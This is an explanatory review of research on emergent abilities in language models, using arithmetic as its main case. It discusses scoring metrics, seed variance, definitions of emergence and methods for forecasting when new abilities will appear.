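| Heuristics | Logit of correct answer | Probability of correct answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1% | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 13% | 2.0 |
| 14 | 7 | 52% | 0.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 96% | 0.04 |

If the model samples its answers from these probabilities, the first five heuristics raise its accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Going from 10 to 14 heuristics raises it by 39 points, although each heuristic adds the same amount to the logit. The loss falls by about 2.4 with the first five heuristics and again with the next five, so it shows early progress that accuracy barely shows.

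How sudden the rise looks depends on how many heuristics the model eventually acquires. In this example, going from 10% to 90% always takes about nine heuristics. That is nearly half of the total if the model ends up with 20, but less than 5% if it ends up with 200.

The example is simpler than a real model. Real heuristics also promote wrong answers, such as 168. Different problems also need different heuristics, so average accuracy rises more slowly than accuracy on any one problem.

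The loss isn't a perfect measure either, because it can fall without the model learning any arithmetic. A model that hasn't learned what follows the equals sign might treat 50,000 tokens as equally likely, giving a loss of 10.8 on the answer. If it learns only that the next token is one of 1,000 numbers, the loss drops to 6.9. Each of those numbers, right or wrong, is now 50 times as probable as before. A fairer test of subtraction would compare the probability of the correct answer with the probabilities of the wrong numbers.

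### Do some abilities stay at chance?

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found that on some tests even smoother scores don't improve from the start, which suggests that scoring isn't the whole explanation for sudden jumps. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, and plotted the results against each model's pretraining loss.

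When any two of the three models had the same loss, they performed about equally well, even if one was much larger. On eight of the 12 tests, performance improved as soon as the loss began to fall. On the other four, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, which corresponds to a typical probability of 11% for the actual next token. These four were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam), GSM8K (a set of math word problems), and a Chinese translation of GSM8K.

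Du and colleagues therefore define an ability as emergent if models with a higher loss lack it and models with a lower loss have it. This definition links emergence across scale with emergence over training. With a fixed amount of data, loss depends on model size roughly as

loss = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^*α*

where *L*∞ is the part of the loss that no model can remove, *N*₀ is a constant and *α* is positive. If an ability needs a loss below *η*, the formula gives the smallest model that can have it:

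*N* = *N*₀ × (*η* − *L*∞)^(−1/*α*)

The same loss threshold can therefore look like a threshold in model size when researchers compare finished models, and like a threshold in training time when they follow a single model. In a separate experiment, Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and all finished close to chance on the four difficult tests.

However, crossing a threshold need not produce a jump. Performance climbed gradually once the loss fell below 2.2. The curve has a corner where improvement begins, but the definition doesn't require a steep rise afterward.

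Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous scores, but only for MMLU and C-Eval. Performance on both still stayed at chance until the same threshold. For the math word problems, which are the closest to arithmetic, they used only exact match on the final answer. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, its score will again be about *p*⁵, so Schaeffer and colleagues' objection still applies to those results.

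The two teams also disagree about the Brier score, which Schaeffer and colleagues had used to remove jumps in LaMDA's results on multiple-choice tests. The score adds up the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better. If each of four options is right equally often, a model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 on average, and a model that always puts 25% on each option scores 0.75. The second model has half the error, even though neither model's answers depend on the question.

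Smooth improvement in the Brier score may therefore mean only that larger models guess less confidently. Du and colleagues suspect that only the largest LaMDA model beat chance on the four tasks, but this is uncertain because they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the scores.

Results from Pythia can't settle the matter, because even its largest model doesn't beat chance on MMLU or GSM8K. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to the training text and tokenizer that Du and colleagues used. A model trained on more arithmetic could presumably add well at a higher overall loss. They suggest that a model may learn patterns such as addition while it still predicts most of its training text poorly.

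### When easy and hard questions cancel out

A score can also stay flat because models get better at some questions and worse at others. In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2024) found this pattern in six multiple-choice tests, including arithmetic from BIG-Bench. They tested 56 models and grouped the questions by difficulty. They scored the models with a version of the Brier score that depends only on the probability of the correct option relative to the others.

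Among models too small to show the ability, performance on easy questions rose with size and then fell, while performance on hard questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly canceled out, so the overall score stayed flat until about the size where performance on easy questions started to improve again.

Wu and Lo attribute the decline on hard questions to models first learning a plausible but wrong approach. For example, on an MMLU physics question about where heat "doesn't" flow, small models gave an average probability of 29% to an option that would be correct without the "doesn't", and 18% to the correct option.

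Part of the pattern could also come from how Wu and Lo sorted the questions. They judged difficulty by how well the models below the threshold did on each question. Suppose the smallest models guess evenly among four options, and slightly larger ones prefer option A without knowing any more. The larger ones will do better when the answer is A and worse when it isn't. Wu and Lo's method would then label the A questions easy and the rest hard, and performance on the two groups would move in opposite directions.

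Their arithmetic result still matters for the dispute over scoring, because it shows that a continuous score doesn't always remove a jump in arithmetic. The continuous score turned a jump into a smooth rise on a test of questions in Persian, but performance on arithmetic and MMLU still improved sharply past the threshold. This doesn't directly contradict the GPT-3 results, since choosing among options is a different task from writing out a sum.

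Wu and Lo also tried to predict the jump from the models below it. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, extended both, and took the average. On arithmetic, MMLU and the Persian test, this predicted the later rise better than the standard method. If the method also works on new tasks, a steep rise can be predictable, whereas the original definition of emergence requires it to be unpredictable. However, they chose the types of curve after seeing the pattern, which made it easier to succeed on these tests.

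### Many small jumps, one smooth curve

Sudden changes can also add up to something that looks gradual. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarizes their model in three assumptions:

- Networks learn separate computations that each reduce the loss.
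- They learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which text calls for each computation falls as a power law down the list.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second skill on the list is needed a quarter as often as the first, the third a ninth as often, and the *k*th 1/*k*² as often. If every missing skill costs the model the same amount each time it is needed, the loss falls in a regular way:

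| Skills learned | Share of avoidable loss that remains |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.06% |

A model that has learned ten times as many skills has about a tenth as much avoidable loss left, which is the smooth power law that researchers observe as models grow. Each improvement here is still a jump. Learning the 100th skill removes only about 0.006% of the original avoidable loss, too little to notice on a chart, but it could raise the score on a test that requires only that skill from 0% to 100% at once.

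Some tasks need several skills. If a sum requires the 5th, 40th and 300th skills on the list, the model can't solve it until it learns the 300th. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a very interesting possible explanation for emergence and say it deserves more study. They also accept that some abilities could appear abruptly while others only seem to.

The evidence from language models is tentative. Michaud and colleagues used a model's gradients, the signals that guide its training, to sort its predictions into skills, and found that the skills' frequencies roughly followed a power law of the expected steepness. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how fast loss falls with model size, but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps. Its alternative, the Domino model, fits the relationship between these two rates better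 in some cases, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes either rate.

Whether arithmetic learning looks gradual or sudden could depend on the level at which it is measured. For example, abrupt changes in single neurons could add up to a gradual rise in the logit of 158, the correct answer to "226 - 68 =". The model's answer to that problem would switch suddenly when 158 got the highest logit, but accuracy over thousands of problems would rise gradually because the model would learn different problems at different times.

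### Would another training run give the same curve?

Most charts of ability against model size include only one training run per size. Each run starts from random weights and usually processes its data in a random order. A number called a seed determines both. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that continuous scores smooth out some jumps, but that others persist as a split between runs that succeed and runs that fail, depending on the seed.

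*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) examined this split in small transformers trained to add. The training numbers had up to 35 digits, and the test numbers had 40. The models wrote each answer backward, starting with the units digit, and used extra markers that showed which digits lined up. For each model size, the team trained 200 models that differed only in their random seeds.

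At many sizes, the models fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly couldn't. As model size increased, the share of models in the first group rose gradually, and so did that group's average accuracy. But the most common result jumped from low to high at one size.

A single run per model size can mislead. Suppose successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 0%, and two researchers each train one model of every size.

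| Model size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Researcher A | Researcher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 9% | 0% | 0% |
| Small | 30% | 27% | 0% | 90% |
| Medium | 60% | 54% | 0% | 90% |
| Large | 90% | 81% | 90% | 90% |

Both researchers would report a sudden jump, but at different sizes. Neither would know that the chance of success had been rising all along.

Zhao and colleagues also scored each problem by the loss on its worst digit, which changes continuously as the model improves. The runs still formed two groups, so exact-match scoring didn't create the split. This is strong evidence against the idea that continuous scores always remove jumps, because the models themselves differed.

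The team also found a real threshold, at a small model size. No run succeeded with fewer than three layers or, when the team varied the width instead, fewer than two attention heads per layer. Above that minimum, some runs succeeded at sizes well below those where most did. A researcher with one run per size would probably overestimate how large a model has to be.

The test measures whether a model can add numbers longer than any it trained on. Even single-layer models added perfectly at the lengths in their training data, although none could add longer numbers. So the results don't show that ordinary addition depends on luck in the same way. The two seeds in Fu and colleagues' three-digit experiment did end very differently, but that model trained on the same problems about 1,000 times.

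Training a large language model hundreds of times would be too expensive, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random weights, and continued training on different mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10% MMLU questions, the smaller model's runs split into a group near 0% accuracy, which hadn't learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. All the larger model's runs scored around or above 25%.

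The jump in this case came mainly from learning the test's format. The runs' general training losses formed a single smooth cluster, but their MMLU results didn't. This complicates the claim by Du and colleagues that models with the same loss perform equally well. The claim may hold on average, or for large differences in loss, but fail near the point where an ability first appears. However, these runs started from a trained model whose last layers had been replaced, which is unusual, and ordinary pretraining might be more stable.

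*PolyPythias* (2025) provides some evidence that training is largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions. The team trained 45 more Pythia models, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes, and compared their test results, internal representations and weights during training.

This makes it less likely that a typical Pythia result is a fluke. Arithmetic could still be an exception, because the Qwen2.5 experiment shows that an ability can vary between seeds even when general performance hardly does. The curve of heuristic neurons comes from a single run of Pythia-6.9B. A run with another seed might produce an equally smooth curve but reach good arithmetic performance much earlier or later than step 23,000.

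## What do these findings imply for the idea of emergence?

Whether gradual formation counts against emergence depends on what "emergence" means. Some researchers call an ability emergent if it appears suddenly and nobody could have predicted it from weaker models. Others require only that the ability was absent before and is present now. In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if a system's parts become organized in a way that allows a simpler description of the whole.

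The question also matters to developers, who can't know what their next model will be able to do if abilities arrive without warning. Better measurements might give early warning if abilities build up inside a model before they show in its output.

### Does emergence have to be sudden?

GPT-3's addition scores are a typical example of sudden, unpredicted change. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) cites three-digit addition accuracies of 1% for the model with about 6 billion parameters, 8% for the 13-billion model and 80% for the 175-billion model.

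The heuristic neurons in Pythia-6.9B don't contradict sudden leaps in scores across models, because they are evidence about the inside of one model. They do weaken the common explanation that such a leap must come from a sudden change in the mechanism, since accuracy can leap while heuristics accumulate steadily. Their gradual formation is therefore evidence against a sudden change in how Pythia does arithmetic, at least after step 23,000, but not against a sudden change in what a model can do.

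If an ability counts as emergent whenever it is absent at one point and present later, then arithmetic is emergent however quickly it forms, but so is everything else a model learns. A stricter definition counts only abilities that the model wasn't explicitly trained for. Arithmetic is a borderline case under this definition, because Pythia's training wasn't designed to teach subtraction but did reward the model for predicting the answer whenever a subtraction appeared in the text.

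The philosopher Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, objects to defining emergence by the shape of a graph. He imagines that developers had built only large models, in which all the abilities appeared easily. Nobody could then have called those abilities emergent by comparing them with smaller models, even though the large models would be the same. He adds that a definition based on sharpness would need a rule for how steep the curve has to be.

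### A simpler description of the whole

Krakauer and colleagues at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research center, use fluids to explain their definition. A physicist who describes a fluid at the molecular level needs the position and momentum of every molecule. With fluid dynamics, the physicist can predict the fluid's behavior from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. Once the physicist knows these, details about individual molecules add almost nothing to the prediction.

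The physicist Philip Anderson gave this idea its slogan in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*. He argued that even if everything follows simple fundamental laws, scientists can't necessarily work out from those laws how large systems behave. Krakauer and colleagues take "different" to mean the new variables and rules that describe the larger system.

They write that emergence in this sense has "no requirement for discontinuity". For example, there is no number of molecules at which a gas suddenly acquires a pressure. Random fluctuations in the pressure shrink roughly with the square root of the number of molecules, from about 10% for 100 molecules to 0.1% for a million, so the simpler description of the gas gradually becomes accurate.

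A sudden improvement isn't enough for emergence either. Some programs do nothing useful until the last part is in place, and Krakauer and colleagues don't count the resulting jump as emergence. They look instead for at least some of five signs:

- Adding more parts produces a new organization.
- A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces one.
- The system forms compressed representations and uses them.
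- It discovers a small set of basic elements from which it can build many others.
- It can use what it learned on one task for different tasks.

By this standard, the small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 is a strong candidate for emergence. A formula made of five waves closely describes its logits, so a short description can replace thousands of weights. It would be just as strong a candidate if its accuracy had risen slowly instead of jumping.

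### Organization or accumulation?

The best case for calling arithmetic in large models a new organization is how they represent numbers. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to GPT-J uses only nine values per number but works almost as well as the model's own representation. It uses the same few circles for every number from 0 to 99, and these circles resemble the basic elements that Krakauer and colleagues look for. Claude 3.5 Haiku also uses one of its addition features to predict the years in journal citations, which is some evidence of reuse.

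The heuristic labels also simplify the mechanism. An exact description of one neuron requires thousands of weights, but a label such as "the result is between 150 and 180" helps predict which problems the model will get wrong without that neuron.

The best counterargument is that a bag of heuristics can improve just by getting bigger. Each neuron adds to a total, and an extra neuron needn't change what the others do. Llama3-8B uses about 3,200 MLP neurons for the roughly 90,000 possible additions of two numbers from 0 to 300. A list of the neurons' labels would be much shorter than a table of all the sums, but far longer than a description of the addition method taught in school, which also works for numbers of any length.

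Krakauer and colleagues see a similar problem in OthelloGPT, a model trained only on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which looked like a compressed model of the game. A later study described this representation as a large "bag of heuristics", so it may be less compressed than it seemed. Krakauer and colleagues associate intelligence with explaining more using fewer ideas, and they contrast a gifted mathematician with "a vast assemblage of diverse calculators".

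These arguments concern different parts of the mechanism. The evidence for organization comes mainly from how models represent numbers when adding, while the evidence for accumulation comes from the neurons that turn those representations into an answer. Multiplication and division do not yet have a comparably simple description, so "accumulation" fits them better.

One test would be to write a program that uses only the heuristic labels and check whether it gives the same answers as the model, including the wrong ones. Kantamneni and Tegmark did something similar for addition when they replaced the inputs to GPT-J's important neurons with modeled waves. Researchers could repeat the test at successive checkpoints. If a short set of rules kept working as the model improved, that would be evidence of organization. If every improvement required more rules, it would look like accumulation. The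 speed of formation can't distinguish the two, because both could develop gradually.

Krakauer and colleagues are also cautious because neural networks can approximate a very wide range of functions, including addition, so training on enough text may simply have programmed addition into the model. They don't think training rules out emergence, though. They accept the flocking of birds as emergent even though evolution shaped each bird's behavior. But they require evidence from inside the system that a simpler description works.

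Havlík's definition of emergence is much easier to meet. He draws on the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a property "weakly emergent" if the only way to derive it from the parts is to simulate the system. Arithmetic in Llama3-8B seems to qualify, because Nikankin and colleagues had to run the model on a grid of problems to learn what its neurons do. But almost everything a large network does would qualify too. Havlík accepts this and concludes that the abilities of such networks must be emergent. His definition therefore can't help decide whether arithmetic is organized differently from a long list of memorized facts.

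### Smooth afterward, unpredictable beforehand

Researchers can fit a smooth curve to all the scores, including the strongest model's, once training is over, but before then they have only the weaker models' scores, which several different curves may fit equally well.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, derived a formula for how the chance of success should grow with the number of parameters *N*:

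chance of success = *e*^(−*cN*^(−*α*))

They also considered a hypothetical model whose success at a task depends on the better of its two circuits for that task. Both circuits follow the formula, but the second starts out weaker and improves faster.

| Parameters | First circuit succeeds | Second circuit succeeds | Model succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.01% | Almost never | 0.01% |
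| 1 billion | 1% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 10 billion | 10% | 40% | 40% |

A researcher who fitted the formula to the two smaller models would predict a score of 10% for the largest, but it would score 40%. The smaller models' scores contain no sign of the second circuit. Once all three scores were known, the researcher could find another formula that fit them well, but it would not have predicted the largest model's score in advance.

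Hu and colleagues found signs of this pattern on a set of eight tasks testing whether models can learn unusual rules from examples. On five, performance grew faster than the formula allows, which they call "accelerated emergence". The other three had too few usable measurements. A formula based on two circuits fitted the accelerating curves better, but Hu and colleagues fitted it afterward rather than predicting the curves. Each task had just 20 questions, and they say they haven't shown that the two circuits exist.

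### Can finer measurements give early warning?

Hu and colleagues did make predictions for other tasks. They noticed that small models usually score zero on hard tests because each question gets only one try. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers until one or two are correct, up to about 100,000 tries, then divides the number of correct answers by the number of tries, so it can detect a success rate of one in 100,000.

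They trained models with 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the scores of a 2.4-billion-parameter model. The table gives their more detailed predictions, made by fitting a separate curve to each question.

| Test | Predicted | Actual | Error relative to actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, models trained on code | 5.987% | 5.990% | 0.05% |
| Writing code, models trained on code and general text | 4.402% | 4.279% | 2.9% |
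| Working out dates | 0.352% | 0.346% | 1.7% |
| Naming films from emojis | 0.311% | 0.261% | 19% |

The paper's other results are a better guide to what the method can do than the 0.05% error highlighted in the abstract. The target model was also only 1.6 times as large as the largest model used for the prediction.

PassUntil suits arithmetic because a random guess is almost never right. If a model gives its answer as a single token, researchers can read the probability of the correct answer directly from the model's output instead of sampling. This should make arithmetic one of the easiest abilities to forecast.

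### Bringing the ability forward

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, 2024) tried to predict when models would start to beat chance on a task, using only models that hadn't yet done so. They fine-tuned those models, meaning they trained them further on examples of the task, and found that the ability then appeared in weaker models than usual. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

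Their forecast runs this relationship backward. They measured the pretraining loss at which the ability appeared with different amounts of fine-tuning data, then extended the trend down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt:

loss at which the ability appears = *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*

Here *D* is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants. Snell and colleagues fitted the constants to results from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model, then checked the forecasts against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

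On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the correct loss. To see how early they could have made it, they removed the later checkpoints. On MMLU, the forecast still worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first one to show the ability. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, but only 2.3 and 1.9 on tests of grammar and common sense. Forecasts made any earlier failed, and on GSM8K one forecast failed even though an earlier one and a later one both succeeded.

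An error of 0.1 in loss can also correspond to a large difference in model size. Snell and colleagues used the same method to forecast when Meta's Llama 2 models would begin to solve a difficult set of programming problems. They placed the threshold about 0.15 below the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model and estimated that reaching it would take a model with about 325 billion parameters, probably between 250 and 500 billion. They could not check this forecast. If their conversion from loss to model size is right, a difference of 0.15 in loss corresponds to a model more than four times as large.

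They compare their results with OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's performance from models trained with about 1,000 times less compute. Those models could already do some of the task, so performance was much easier to predict.

Snell and colleagues don't know why fine-tuning works. It might reveal an ability that is already present, or it might speed up the formation of a new one. For arithmetic, researchers could investigate this by counting heuristic neurons before and after fine-tuning on sums.

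### Looking inside for a warning

An internal measure can give early warning of an ability only if the mechanism behind it forms before test scores improve. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes two cases of this in language models. In one, attention patterns that reflect grammar formed before scores on a grammar test improved. In the other, circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was flat, and performance then improved rapidly. The survey also cautions that nobody has shown that the numerical results from grokking experiments carry over to large-scale pretraining.

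*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint based mostly on very small models, is the most direct test of such a forecast. It studies the copying of repeated sequences, which requires one attention head that attends to the previous token and then an induction head that uses the first head's output. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds and used the formation of the previous-token head to predict when each would learn to copy.

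The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Models whose heads formed earlier almost always learned to copy earlier (rank correlation 0.977). A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, when copying was already developing.

Howe then fixed the forecasting rule before testing it on new models. The forecasts covered the correct time for all 10 models with a different width and for 9 of 10 models trained on a different artificial language.

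The rule failed in a language where knowing the previous token was useful for other reasons. Howe trained ten models there that had no way to learn copying, and the previous-token head formed in all of them, each time a false alarm. Also requiring early signs of copying in the model's behavior removed the false alarms. The lead of 975 steps did not stay fixed when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the lead, although the signal still came about 84% of the way to the appearance of copying.

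Arithmetic has a similar risk of false alarms. An alarm based on waves would have gone off for the LSTM that Fu and colleagues trained, although they couldn't recover last digits from its embeddings with a probe. Heuristic neurons contribute more directly to the answer, but some of them might also form for tasks other than sums, such as predicting dates or page numbers.

Liu and colleagues used a different internal measure, a list of numbers that summarizes a model's activity while it performs a task. They predicted one task's learning curve from the curves of tasks with similar summaries, and explained 68% to 84% of the variation, depending on the model. The prediction for each training step uses the other tasks' scores at that same step, so it isn't a forecast. The summaries also come only from prompts that the model answers correctly, so researchers can't make one for an ability that hasn't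 appeared yet.

### Where forecasts break down

Forecasts of test scores have a poor record overall. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), one analysis found that as few as 39% of tasks improve reliably with scale, and better metrics remove only some of the irregularity. That analysis, *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), explains that when an ability emerges abruptly, the curve before the change doesn't describe what comes after it, so extending that curve isn't useful for forecasting.

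*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) reports that small models' scores on MATH500, a set of competition problems, were noisy and sometimes moved in the opposite direction from larger models' scores. The paper proposes rBridge, which instead measures how well a small model predicts a stronger model's written solution, giving more weight to the important tokens. Small models evaluated this way were better predictors of large models' performance than models 7 to 13 times their size evaluated by test scores.

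Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, also measure how models predict an expert's solution, but combine many statistics, such as how often the expert's next token is among the model's top choices. They tried to rank 18 finished models on difficult tests without using their scores on those tests. The resulting rankings had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the true order, compared with 0.36 for rankings based on the loss on general text and 0.33 for those based on rBridge. So a measure can work well for one kind of forecast but poorly for another.

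Patel and colleagues also report that they predicted accuracy later in training, over an 18-fold increase in compute, with about half the error of other methods. This range is much longer than the one Snell and colleagues achieved, but the results aren't directly comparable, because it is easier to predict the accuracy of a model that is already improving than to predict when a model will first beat chance.

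Changes in the training data also make forecasting harder. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that models with the same pretraining loss have similar abilities if they were pretrained on the same data. A forecast based on the main stage of OLMo 2 1B's training would probably have missed the model's jump in addition accuracy during annealing, when the data changed.

### Can arithmetic stand for other abilities?

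Arithmetic may form more gradually than most abilities because many of its parts are useful on their own. By contrast, an induction head cannot copy until another head supplies the required information, and copying appears abruptly. The evidence from Pythia's heuristics therefore applies better to abilities made of many independent parts than to abilities that depend on a chain of steps.

Models don't always learn the parts of a task before the whole, though. Liu and colleagues built tasks by combining simpler ones, such as changing a verb to its "-ing" form and then writing it in capitals. In 54 of 76 comparisons, the combined task appeared no earlier than its components. In 19 it appeared before one of them, and in three before both. A developer who waited for every component to appear would sometimes get the warning after the combined task had already appeared.

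Arithmetic is also unusually easy to study because its answers are exact. A researcher can generate thousands of new sums, check each answer automatically and measure the probability the model gave to the correct one. Snell and colleagues want to predict abilities such as deception and writing malicious software, which have no single correct answer. They also suspect that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills.

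Even the successful forecasts start with an ability that someone has already identified. PassUntil needs a way to recognize a correct answer, fine-tuning needs examples of the task, and Howe needed to know the attention head on which copying depends. None of these methods would help developers predict an ability that nobody had thought to test.
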